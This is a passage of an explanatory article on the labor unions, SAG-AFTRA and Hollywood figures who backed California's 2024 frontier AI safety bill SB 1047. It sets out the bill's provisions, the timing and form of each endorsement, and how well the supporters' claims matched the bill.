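# Hollywood and Union Support for California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

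## Background: the bill, the unions and the AI disputes of 2023 and 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill dealt with catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI model causes or enables mass casualties or very large damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

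In September 2024, several labor unions and more than a hundred actors, writers and directors urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The best known of the unions was SAG-AFTRA, whose members include most screen actors in the United States. In 2023 its members went on strike against the film studios, partly over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness that can perform in that person's place. SB 1047 had no rules on digital replicas or on jobs in film or television.

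### What SB 1047 would have required

Very few companies would have come under the bill. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) could also have come under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would have been adjusted only for inflation.

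These limits were at or beyond the edge of what companies had built by then. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 18 hearing, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, but not harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A model that lawfully put a million people out of work would not have met this definition, and neither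 would a model that imitated an actor's voice.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which safeguards it applied and when it would shut the model down. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. Before release, the developer would have to assess the model for that risk, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign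 an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values set in training that determine how the model responds.

Much of the public argument was about the shutdown rule. Some developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, feared they would have to install a permanent off switch. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the rule applied only to models the developer controlled, and the final definition of "full shutdown" includes that limit. The staff also argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow.

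The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek injunctions and uncapped damages, including punitive damages. Developers could not use a contract to shift their liability onto customers.

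Two other parts of the bill were closer to unions' usual concerns, and the first protected whistleblowers. It barred developers from using retaliation or employment terms to stop employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. The protection extended to contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers, and it covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. Developers also had to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns within the company and update them monthly on its response.

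The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, that would widen access to computing power. A 14-member consortium would draw up the plan, with members from universities, public-interest groups, technical experts, state agencies and "impacted workforce labor organizations". The plan had to include recommendations on giving priority to the existing public-sector workforce. None of this would have taken effect until the Legislature funded it in a budget. The bill reserved no seat for labor on its main oversight body, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with places for the AI industry, the open-source community, academics and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

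### Sponsors and passage

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside organizations that propose it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, none of them a union. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that campaigns for cash support to households and against concentrated corporate power. Encode Justice was a youth organization that Sneha Revanur had founded as a high-school student. The bill's opponents in June included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

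The bill met little resistance at first. The Senate passed it on May 21, 2024 by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes*. Two Assembly committees then approved it, Privacy and Consumer Protection on June 18 (8 to 0) and Judiciary on July 2 (9 to 1). The committees spent 55 and 42 minutes on the bill, compared with four minutes on the Senate floor in May, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a page from the news organization's legislative database.

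Wiener changed the text considerably over the summer, partly in response to criticism from AI companies. The June version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to receive safety documents and accredit auditors. It also asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a dangerous model. The final version dropped the division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care. It also dropped a rule that would have made developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters publish uniform price schedules, and barred them from anticompetitive conduct in deciding who got access and at what price. That rule was the bill's most direct check on the market power of AI companies, and it was removed before the September endorsements.

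The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28. Reports of the count differ. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg that evening, gave 41 to 9, and CalMatters (2024) gave 48 to 15 the next day. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* is 48 to 16. This is probably because Assembly members can add or change votes after the result as long as the outcome stands. The 41 votes in Ghaffary's report are also the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-member Assembly. The Senate had to vote again because the text had changed since May. It agreed to the amendments on August 29 by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Eight more senators voted no than in May.

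### The unions

SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, including screen actors, broadcasters, recording artists, stunt performers and voice actors. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged to form it in 2012. It negotiates national contracts that set minimum pay and conditions. In film and television, it bargains mainly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios and streaming services. Most members work irregularly on short jobs, so the terms of a single contract matter a great deal to them.

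SEIU, the Service Employees International Union, is far larger, with about two million members, and has little to do with Hollywood. In California it represents hospital and nursing-home staff, home-care workers, janitors, security guards and many state and county employees. The California Federation of Labor Unions is the statewide arm of the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of American unions, and speaks for member unions that together have more than two million workers. It lobbies the Legislature and supports candidates, but does not bargain with employers over wages. SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, which SEIU left in 2005 and did not rejoin until January 2025.

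Of these bodies, only SAG-AFTRA had made AI the subject of a national strike.

### Digital replicas: the 2023 strike and the laws of 2024

The Writers Guild of America struck from May to September 2023 and won a rule that studios could not treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days, from July 14 to November 9. Pay and streaming residuals were at least as important to that strike as AI, but actors also feared that a studio could scan them for one day's wage and then use the scan indefinitely.

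The contract that ended the strike set different rules for replicas depending on how the studio makes them. If the actor takes part, for instance in a body scan, the studio must get clear consent and give a reasonably specific description of how it intends to use the replica. If the studio uses the replica in the same film, it must pay the actor for the days the performance would have taken in person. To use it in another project, the studio must get new consent and negotiate pay again. If the studio builds the replica from existing footage without the actor's participation, it still needs consent and must bargain over pay, but the contract sets no minimum. Studios may not use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required number of human extras.

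The terms were weaker for "synthetic performers", artificial characters that resemble no particular person. For these, the studios promised to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Some members thought this far too little and campaigned against the contract, but members ratified it in December 2023 with 78 percent of the vote. Video games have a separate contract. On July 26, 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, SAG-AFTRA went on strike against major game companies, mainly over AI protections.

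A union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so SAG-AFTRA backed two California bills that would apply more broadly. Newsom signed both on September 17, 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047.

AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, covers living performers' contracts. It makes a clause unenforceable if the clause allows a digital replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose contract covers them. The rest of the contract remains in force. A performer whose lawyer negotiated the replica terms can therefore still be bound by a vague clause. The law most helps people with no representation, and in effect it extends the strike's demand for specific consent to work outside union contracts.

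AB 1836, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the heirs' consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a deceased celebrity in a film, television program or sound recording. California already gave heirs control over commercial uses of a celebrity's name, voice and likeness for 70 years after the celebrity's death, but it broadly exempted films and other expressive works. Under the new law, anyone who uses a replica without consent owes at least $10,000, or the actual damages if these are higher. Exceptions remain for news, commentary, satire, documentary and some biographical uses.

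Bauer-Kahan and Kalra also chaired the two Assembly committees that heard SB 1047, so the Legislature, and often the same members, considered both kinds of AI law at the same time. The two kinds overlap little. AB 2602 and AB 1836 protect identifiable people against a specific use of their voice or face, whatever the size of the model that makes the copy. SB 1047's coverage depended primarily on the size of the model, and the tools that performers had encountered by 2024, such as voice cloning and face replacement, were mostly specialized systems that probably cost a small fraction of $100 million to train.

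The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to Newsom has no provision about performers, their likenesses or their contracts. Its only rule on terms of employment protects whistleblowers who work for AI developers. The text mentions deepfakes once, in the introductory digest's summary of existing law, and human creativity once, in a list of things that AI might improve. Actors who had signed away a digital replica in a vague clause could instead look to AB 2602, and actors' heirs could look to AB 1836.

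## The union endorsements: who gave them, when and in what form

On September 29, 2024, the day of the veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 named five unions among its supporters: SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. UFCW represents mainly grocery, retail and meatpacking workers, and Iron Workers members put up the steel in buildings and bridges. The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed the unions in a parenthesis in their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), without giving dates or explaining what each union had done.

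The five unions supported the bill in different ways and at different times. An ironworkers' council had publicly supported it since April. SAG-AFTRA, the best known of the five, joined eleven days after the Legislature passed it.

### What it takes to support a bill

No union sponsored SB 1047. Sponsorship is the most demanding kind of support, because a sponsor usually finds witnesses for the hearings and pays lobbyists to work for the bill's passage.

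Registered support takes far less effort. An organization sends a letter to the committee that is about to hear the bill, and the committee's staff list its name at the end of their published analysis. An organization can also be listed for signing someone else's letter. A student group at Harvard and a marketing firm were both on the lists for SB 1047. Supporters can also come to the hearing, where the chair lets them give their name and organization and say they support the bill after the main witnesses have spoken, which legislators call "me too" testimony.

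Once both houses have passed a bill, its supporters turn to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature, but cannot rewrite it. A union that writes to him can add weight to the campaign but can no longer get the text changed, as it could have by registering in the spring.

Unions can also spend money, lend staff, or ask their members to call or write. The spending is hard to trace in California because organizations that employ lobbyists report each quarter which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, but do not have to divide the total by bill. Who turned up and who gave interviews are better evidence of effort.

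### Labor on the committee lists

The first union listed in support of SB 1047 was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity, a regional body of the Iron Workers. Senate Judiciary Committee staff included it among 41 supporters for the bill's April 2 hearing. In the summary that opens the committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff wrote that the bill had the support of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but the district council was the only labor organization on their list. Most of the other supporters were AI safety nonprofits, research groups, startups and investors.

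The staff did not quote the ironworkers when summarizing the positions of supporters and opponents. The union's reasons are hard to guess, because ironworkers help build data centers and had nothing obvious to gain from a quarrel with AI companies.

No union spoke when the bill went before the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee on April 23. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), the two main witnesses in support came from Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Three more people gave "me too" testimony: a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the founder of an AI startup, and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology.

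By June 18, when the bill reached its first Assembly committee, the ironworkers had dropped off the list and SEIU had joined it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California State Council of SEIU, which lobbies in Sacramento for the union's California locals and represents roughly 700,000 members. News reports in September credited the endorsement to the whole union rather than to its state council.

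The ironworkers probably still supported the bill in June, although they were missing from that month's list. Klein had spoken for it in April, and in September the sponsors still counted the Iron Workers as supporters. Four other supporters from April were also missing in June: the Future of Life Institute, the AI startup Imbue, the Foresight Institute and ForHumanity. The sponsors still counted Imbue in September too. The names were probably missing because each committee compiles its list from the letters it receives, and some organizations did not write a second time.

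Otherwise the lists barely changed. Of the 39 names in June, 36 appear on both. Each list includes one labor body, and SAG-AFTRA, UFCW and the Federation appear on neither. This suggests that unions were not a driving force behind the bill in the spring. Over the same weeks the number of outright opponents rose from 9 to 19, as business groups such as the National Federation of Independent Business and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group joined the technology trade associations.

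The June analysis does not include SEIU's reasons for supporting the bill, just as the April analysis does not include the ironworkers'. The Assembly staff quoted three letters of support, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and a coalition of labs, startups and other groups. Their opening summary described the supporters as "a variety of advocacy groups" and did not mention labor.

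The changes Wiener made to the bill after June offer a clue, however. They added labor members to the CalCompute consortium and a priority for public-sector workers. The April and June versions had drawn the planners from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector. The whistleblower section also moved in labor's direction, since it now covered reports to the labor commissioner, which the staff's June description did not mention. Wiener had promised the committee that heard the bill in June to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand those protections.

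SEIU may have asked for the CalCompute language, since it represents tens of thousands of state employees and supported the bill in June. This is only an inference from dates and interests, and Wiener's office or another union could have proposed the same words.

### SAG-AFTRA's letter and its call to members

SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while SB 1047 was in the Legislature, the entertainment trade paper Variety reported after the veto. The bill had its first committee hearing in April and its last floor votes in August.

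SAG-AFTRA put its effort in Sacramento that summer into the two digital replica bills. On August 28, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) quoted Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, who called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities". When the Senate passed AB 1836 later that week, SAG-AFTRA described both bills as a priority. The union was also a month into its strike against video game companies. A bill about models that nobody had yet built would have been a much lower priority, which is probably enough to explain the union's silence.

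On September 9, after the Legislature had passed SB 1047, SAG-AFTRA's Sacramento lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to urge Newsom to sign it. Newsom had until the end of the month to decide.

Two days later Garrison Lovely (2024), a journalist writing for The Verge, published the letter in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*. In it the union described SB 1047 as requiring developers to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of biological weapons. So the union understood that the bill was not about replicas. Gusman cited different dangers from the union's own experience, including deepfake nude and pornographic images of SAG-AFTRA members and the theft of performers' likenesses. He argued that policymakers had a duty to protect the union's members and the public, and called the bill "a measured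 first step to get us there".

Lovely published it alongside letters from the National Organization for Women, a feminist organization with around 500,000 members, and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also released an open letter on the same Monday that Gusman wrote. Lovely did not say how he obtained the three letters, but a reporter who gets three at once has usually had help from a campaign, and the sponsors were running one.

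On September 10, the day after the letter, SAG-AFTRA asked its members on X to support the bill. No one published how many did. The three sponsors claimed more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition from Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. They did not say how many of the callers or signers were actors. Even if every caller had been a SAG-AFTRA member, they would have made up about 2.5 percent of the union.

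The sponsors did most of the organizing. In mid-September a campaign page called *Help spread the word!* asked online creators to record short videos urging Newsom to sign. It offered them talking points, draft scripts and feedback from the sponsors, and linked to Lovely's article as one of three news items. The union contributed its name and some of its best-known people. Jeffrey Bennett, its general counsel, explained its position to Variety. On the day of the veto, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, and three members of its national board: Frances Fisher, Sean Astin and Jason George. Mark Ruffalo was listed under the same heading as an "actor and activist", with no union office. Reporters had to arrange these interviews through the Center for AI Safety. The list included no one from the other four unions.

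The union itself gave this endorsement, through its own lobbyist. Two weeks later, on September 24, more than 125 actors, filmmakers and others in entertainment released a separate open letter to Newsom, writing as individuals. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) covered the letter the same day. The letter and the union's endorsement are easy to confuse, and The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* presented the letter as SAG-AFTRA members using their "star power".

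According to Variety, the union had never before taken a position on the wider risks of AI outside entertainment. Its earlier record supports this, since the 2023 strike, the two replica bills and the federal NO FAKES Act, a proposed law against unauthorized deepfakes, all concerned performers' own work, voices or faces.

How much the union risked by endorsing SB 1047 is debatable. When Gusman wrote, the union's own bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, had passed, so it no longer needed legislators' votes for them, and SB 1047 could no longer be amended. But both union bills still needed Governor Newsom's signature, which gave the union some reason not to press him on a third bill that much of the technology industry was fighting. Newsom signed the union's two bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters eight days after the date of Gusman's letter.

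### UFCW and the Federation

Much less is clear about the endorsements from UFCW and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The sponsors named both on September 29 but gave no date, document or reason for either. "UFCW" could mean the international union, one of its local branches, or the regional council that handles much of its lobbying in California. The regional council is most likely, since California bodies appeared on the committee lists in the two comparable cases, SEIU and the Iron Workers.

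UFCW and the Federation are both missing from the April and June lists, so their support probably dates from the second half of June or later. In his September 11 article, Lovely named SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation, which had both joined the list by June, as organizations that had already come out for the bill. He did not mention UFCW or the Federation, which hints that their support came later, but he was giving examples and may have just picked two.

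The campaign's own tally, from the day of its defeat, is poor evidence of how hard anyone worked for the bill but better evidence that the unions endorsed it, because a union that had never backed it could easily have objected. Legislative staff had also listed bodies of two of the five unions as supporters, and SAG-AFTRA's letter was public.

| Union | Body that acted | Form of support | Earliest date | Source |
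|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | District council for California and vicinity | Registered with a Senate committee | April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| SEIU | California State Council | Registered with an Assembly committee | June 18 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| SAG-AFTRA | The union itself, through its lobbyist | Letter to the governor, call to members, officers available for interviews | September 9 | Variety |
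| UFCW | Not specified | Named by the sponsors | September 29 | Sponsors' release |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | The Federation | Named by the sponsors | September 29 | Sponsors' release |

The combined membership of these five endorsers is not a good measure of the bill's labor support. The Federation represents other unions, including many California locals of UFCW and the Iron Workers, so the total would count many people twice. Most of those members also had no say in the endorsements, since officers and staff normally decide a union's position on a bill without a member vote.

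The campaign's leaders did not treat labor as central either. In his statement on the veto, Wiener praised civil society leaders "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" for finding their voice on AI. Neither he nor the three sponsors mentioned unions in their statements, though he may have counted SAG-AFTRA as part of Hollywood.

### The Hollywood bodies that took no position

SAG-AFTRA was the only entertainment union to endorse the bill. Variety reported that the other Hollywood unions and the companies did not get involved. It did not list them, but its description covers the studios, the Directors Guild, IATSE, which represents film crews, and the Writers Guild, which had won its own AI terms in the 2023 strike.

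Variety noted in the same article that the Hollywood unions were backing a different AI bill in Congress, by Representative Adam Schiff, that would make AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted work. Schiff's bill concerned the scripts, films and drawings that the unions' own members had made and AI companies had used as training data. SB 1047, as Variety pointed out, applied only to models that did not yet exist.

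The Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design the look of films, animation and games, supported AB 2013, a California bill much like Schiff's. It requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train their models, including whether it contains copyrighted work, but not to list every item or pay anyone. Deana Igelsrud, the association's policy advocate, called the bill "very general, but it's a start". With only one policy advocate, the association had to choose its bills, and AB 2013 dealt directly with the use of its members' work as training data.

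The National Association of Voice Actors, like SAG-AFTRA, endorsed the bill. On September 19, its president, Tim Friedlander, and Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047. They were the only signatories. The association is a nonprofit that advocates for people in the trade and does not bargain with employers, so its letter does not contradict Variety's account of the unions.

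SAG-AFTRA's letter named the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent and also cited its members' experience. The joint letter did not mention weapons or attacks on infrastructure, or discuss the cloning of voice actors' voices. Its one concrete example was a fake campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris. Friedlander and Ayrapetyan argued mainly from principle, saying that technology companies had failed to regulate themselves, that public trust in AI was falling, and that regulation could coexist with innovation. They recommended SB 1047 and AB 2013 together to make companies more open and accountable. Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047.

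## The open letter from actors, writers and directors

On September 24, 2024, six days before Newsom's deadline, more than 125 people from film, television and music published an open letter urging him to sign SB 1047. They signed as individuals and posted the letter on a website called Artists for Safe AI. Garrison Lovely, who covered the letter that day for The Verge, knew of no earlier organized effort by celebrities to win AI rules that went beyond their own industry's interests.

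### What the signers wrote

The signers began by thanking Newsom for AB 2602 and AB 1836, the digital replica laws he had signed a week earlier. But a person in touch with the celebrities told Lovely anonymously that some of them thought Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the two replica bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had dealt with AI, and that he would then veto SB 1047, the bill that mattered most. The same person said that many others trusted him to sign it.

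The signers also wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone". This described the bill correctly, but it gave up their best reason to be heard. An actor can tell a governor what it is like to sign away a body scan, but has no special knowledge of biological weapons.

The signers relied on people who knew the technology. They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", and cited an open letter that more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies had released on September 9. Those employees had warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In a passage that Deadline reproduced, the signers added that SB 1047 would put in place the safeguards these insiders wanted. This was accurate, since the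 employees had written in support of the bill and the bill's definition of critical harm covered both dangers.

The signers were less fair to the other side, writing of "billionaire opponents" who dismissed the danger as fantasy. Lovely had reported earlier in the month that investors were leading the fight against the bill, above all the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, had also asked for a veto. The Los Angeles Times reported that they were worried about innovation and pointed to work already under way in Congress. Someone could hold either objection and still believe the danger was real. Among AI experts, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, backed the bill, while Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford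 computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", thought it would harm the American AI industry.

The signers also argued that the bill was popular, writing that the Legislature had passed it by large majorities and that 77 percent of Californians approved of it. The majorities were real, but the poll figure is less reliable. The bill's sponsors used the same 77 percent in their press release on the day of the veto, so it probably reached the signers through the campaign. In *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2024) described another poll, whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. It found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Few voters have read any bill, so their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it, and a poll with wording that both sides accept is a better guide. Even in that poll,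 the bill had more than twice as many supporters as opponents.

The signers then appealed to Newsom as supporters he might disappoint. They told him that they had voted for him and wanted to go on believing he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Several had campaigned for him or given him money. "We voted for you" cannot have been true of everyone on the list, because the signers had just written that "most" of them lived in California.

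They also praised the "dazzling potential" of AI, unlike people who simply wanted less of it, and asked Newsom to let California set an example for the whole United States and the rest of the world. MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024), a notice from a regulatory news service, reproduced this request. SB 1047 could have had influence outside California because it would have applied to any company that trained a large enough model and did business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, and no large AI company was likely to leave a market of that size.

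### Who signed

News reports named about two dozen of the signers, most of them actors. The actors included Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Mahershala Ali, Pedro Pascal, Jessica Chastain, Alec Baldwin, Ron Perlman, Connie Britton and Ramy Youssef. *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times story, also lists Debra Messing. The directors included Ava DuVernay, Judd Apatow and Adam McKay. The television writers and producers J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, the songwriter Diane Warren and the musician Grimes also signed.

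The Directors Guild and the Writers Guild had stayed out of the debate over SB 1047, so an open letter was the obvious way for their members to take a position. It may also have suited producers, who could sign without asking a studio.

The other well-known signers were leaders of SAG-AFTRA. They included Fran Drescher, the union's president; Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its national executive director and chief negotiator; and Joely Fisher, its secretary-treasurer. The Verge counted another 12 signers from the union's national board, including Sean Astin, who played Sam in the *Lord of the Rings* films, and the comedian Rosie O'Donnell. These 15 people made up roughly an eighth of the original list.

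Accounts differ on the number of signatories. The Los Angeles Times, MLex and The Verge reported more than 125 when the letter was released. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reposted a press excerpt with the figure "more than 120 actors and producers", which is consistent with the higher number. Five days after the letter came out, the bill's three sponsors claimed the support of "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" in their statement on the veto.

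The sponsors did not explain the increase of about 55. Most likely, people kept signing after the letter came out. Hamill and Frances Fisher were still promoting the bill on social media the next day, and signatories as well known as Pedro Pascal and Jane Fonda probably made others more willing to sign. The sponsors may also have counted artists who had supported the bill in other ways, such as in a video. That could explain only a small part of the difference, since The Verge had found just 11 SAG-AFTRA members who posted before the letter, and several of them also signed it. The figure of 180 comes from the campaign, and nobody outside it seems to have checked it.

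### What an officer's signature commits the union to

A union president who signs an open letter formally commits the union to very little. She does not commit its funds or staff, and certainly not its members. The union could remain neutral, or lose interest the following year, without going back on its word. Even if all 180 artists who signed had belonged to SAG-AFTRA, they would have been about one member in 900.

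In practice, the line between personal and union support is less clear, particularly for Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland. She was the union's elected head and he ran its staff, so neither could easily have signed against union policy. SAG-AFTRA had already committed itself to supporting SB 1047 through its lobbyist's September 9 letter and its 2024 list of AI legislation. According to The Verge, the list also included 18 other state and federal bills, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

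The officers' signatures did make it easier to believe that the union cared about the bill. A lobbyist's letter can be a favor to allies, but that would have been harder to believe after Drescher, Fisher and Crabtree-Ireland signed, because by SAG-AFTRA's account they were the three officers who had met Newsom at the union's headquarters a week before, when he signed the replica bills there. Lovely concluded that the union's support was becoming more than a "marriage of convenience" with other critics of the technology companies. That seems right about the leadership, but the signatures are weaker evidence of how much the union would have given up for the bill, since signing a letter takes little effort.

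Joely Fisher, who signed the letter, told Lovely that "our community" cared about safe AI and that "many of us" had come together to urge Newsom to sign the bill. She did not claim to speak for the union. She co-chaired the union's Government Affairs and Public Policy Committee in 2025, according to SAG-AFTRA, with Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor on the national board who also campaigned for the bill. If they already co-chaired it in September 2024, they had a large part in deciding what the union asked of Newsom while also urging him as private citizens to sign.

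### The campaign around the letter

At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill before the letter came out, including Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo, Alyssa Milano, Piper Perabo, Astin and the comedian Adam Conover. Some posted videos of themselves speaking to the camera. In the same weeks, the bill's sponsors were asking influencers for videos in this format on their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, and suggested that 30 seconds would be enough.

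Astin also published a long personal letter to Newsom on X on September 24. He mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration and argued that SB 1047 was still needed despite the laws Newsom had already signed, because it was the only bill to deal with the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. SAG-AFTRA members elected him president a year later.

The evidence is mixed on how much of this was the sponsors' work. They drafted scripts for creators and offered interviews with artists, which suggests that much of it was. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, made a stronger claim, which Alexander quotes. He wrote that Encode Justice, the youth group among the sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk. He claimed that some of them dismissed the risk altogether and supported the bill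 out of a general dislike of AI.

However, the anonymous source told The Verge that one of the signers had written the letter, and that many of them had read the whole bill and formed opinions about particular provisions. Lovely took the signer's authorship as a sign of real enthusiasm. But the source plainly wanted the support to look sincere, and may have worked with the campaign. Even if the account is true, it is evidence of one person's enthusiasm, since the other signers only had to read a page of text and agree to sign.

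The two accounts are compatible. Campaigns often find the signers, supply the facts and let a sympathetic writer draft the text, and the 77 percent figure in the letter looks like one of those supplied facts. Recruited signers may still have had views of their own.

The posts themselves are better evidence, because some are unlike anything a sponsor would have drafted. Conover called much of the talk about a "robot uprising" "fluff and BS and marketing," then criticized the billionaires who ran the industry. The parent organization of the bill's lead sponsor was best known for a statement that AI might cause human extinction, so its staff are unlikely to have suggested that line. Conover also fits Ball's description at least partly, since he dismissed the most famous catastrophe scenario and still backed the bill. But he also said the industry was causing real risks, which is more than a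 dislike of technology.

Gordon-Levitt does not fit it at all. Alexander, who got his information from supporters of the bill, called him a long-time effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, and preventing AI catastrophe is one of its main causes. Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, was one of the OpenAI board members who voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. McKay had made *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore scientists' warnings of a disaster from space, and George told Lovely that Hinton reminded him of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb. Nobody surveyed the signers, so the proportions are unknown. The hundred SAG-AFTRA members Ball referred to were probably the letter's signers, who also included directors and musicians.

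As Alexander noted, the open letter showed a more specific interest in extreme risks than the union's letter did. But a group letter is better evidence of what its writer thinks than of what its signers think, and the signers' own videos and interviews varied much more.

### Checking what supporters said the bill would do

Ruffalo's post matches the bill least closely. In *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, Tricia Crimmins reported for the Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, that he had written on Instagram that AI could help with "terrorist attacks", "steal jobs" and create deepfakes. In a video he asked Newsom to protect people "from the worst harms of AI". Readers would probably have assumed that SB 1047 dealt with terrorism, job losses and deepfakes.

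He was broadly right about terrorism. *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), a client summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists weapons that cause mass casualties first among the bill's critical harms. A terrorist group using a very large model to make a pathogen was close to the main case the bill's drafters had in mind. The bill would not have covered a bombing that killed three people, even if a chatbot had helped plan it, or a weapon made with a model below the cost threshold.

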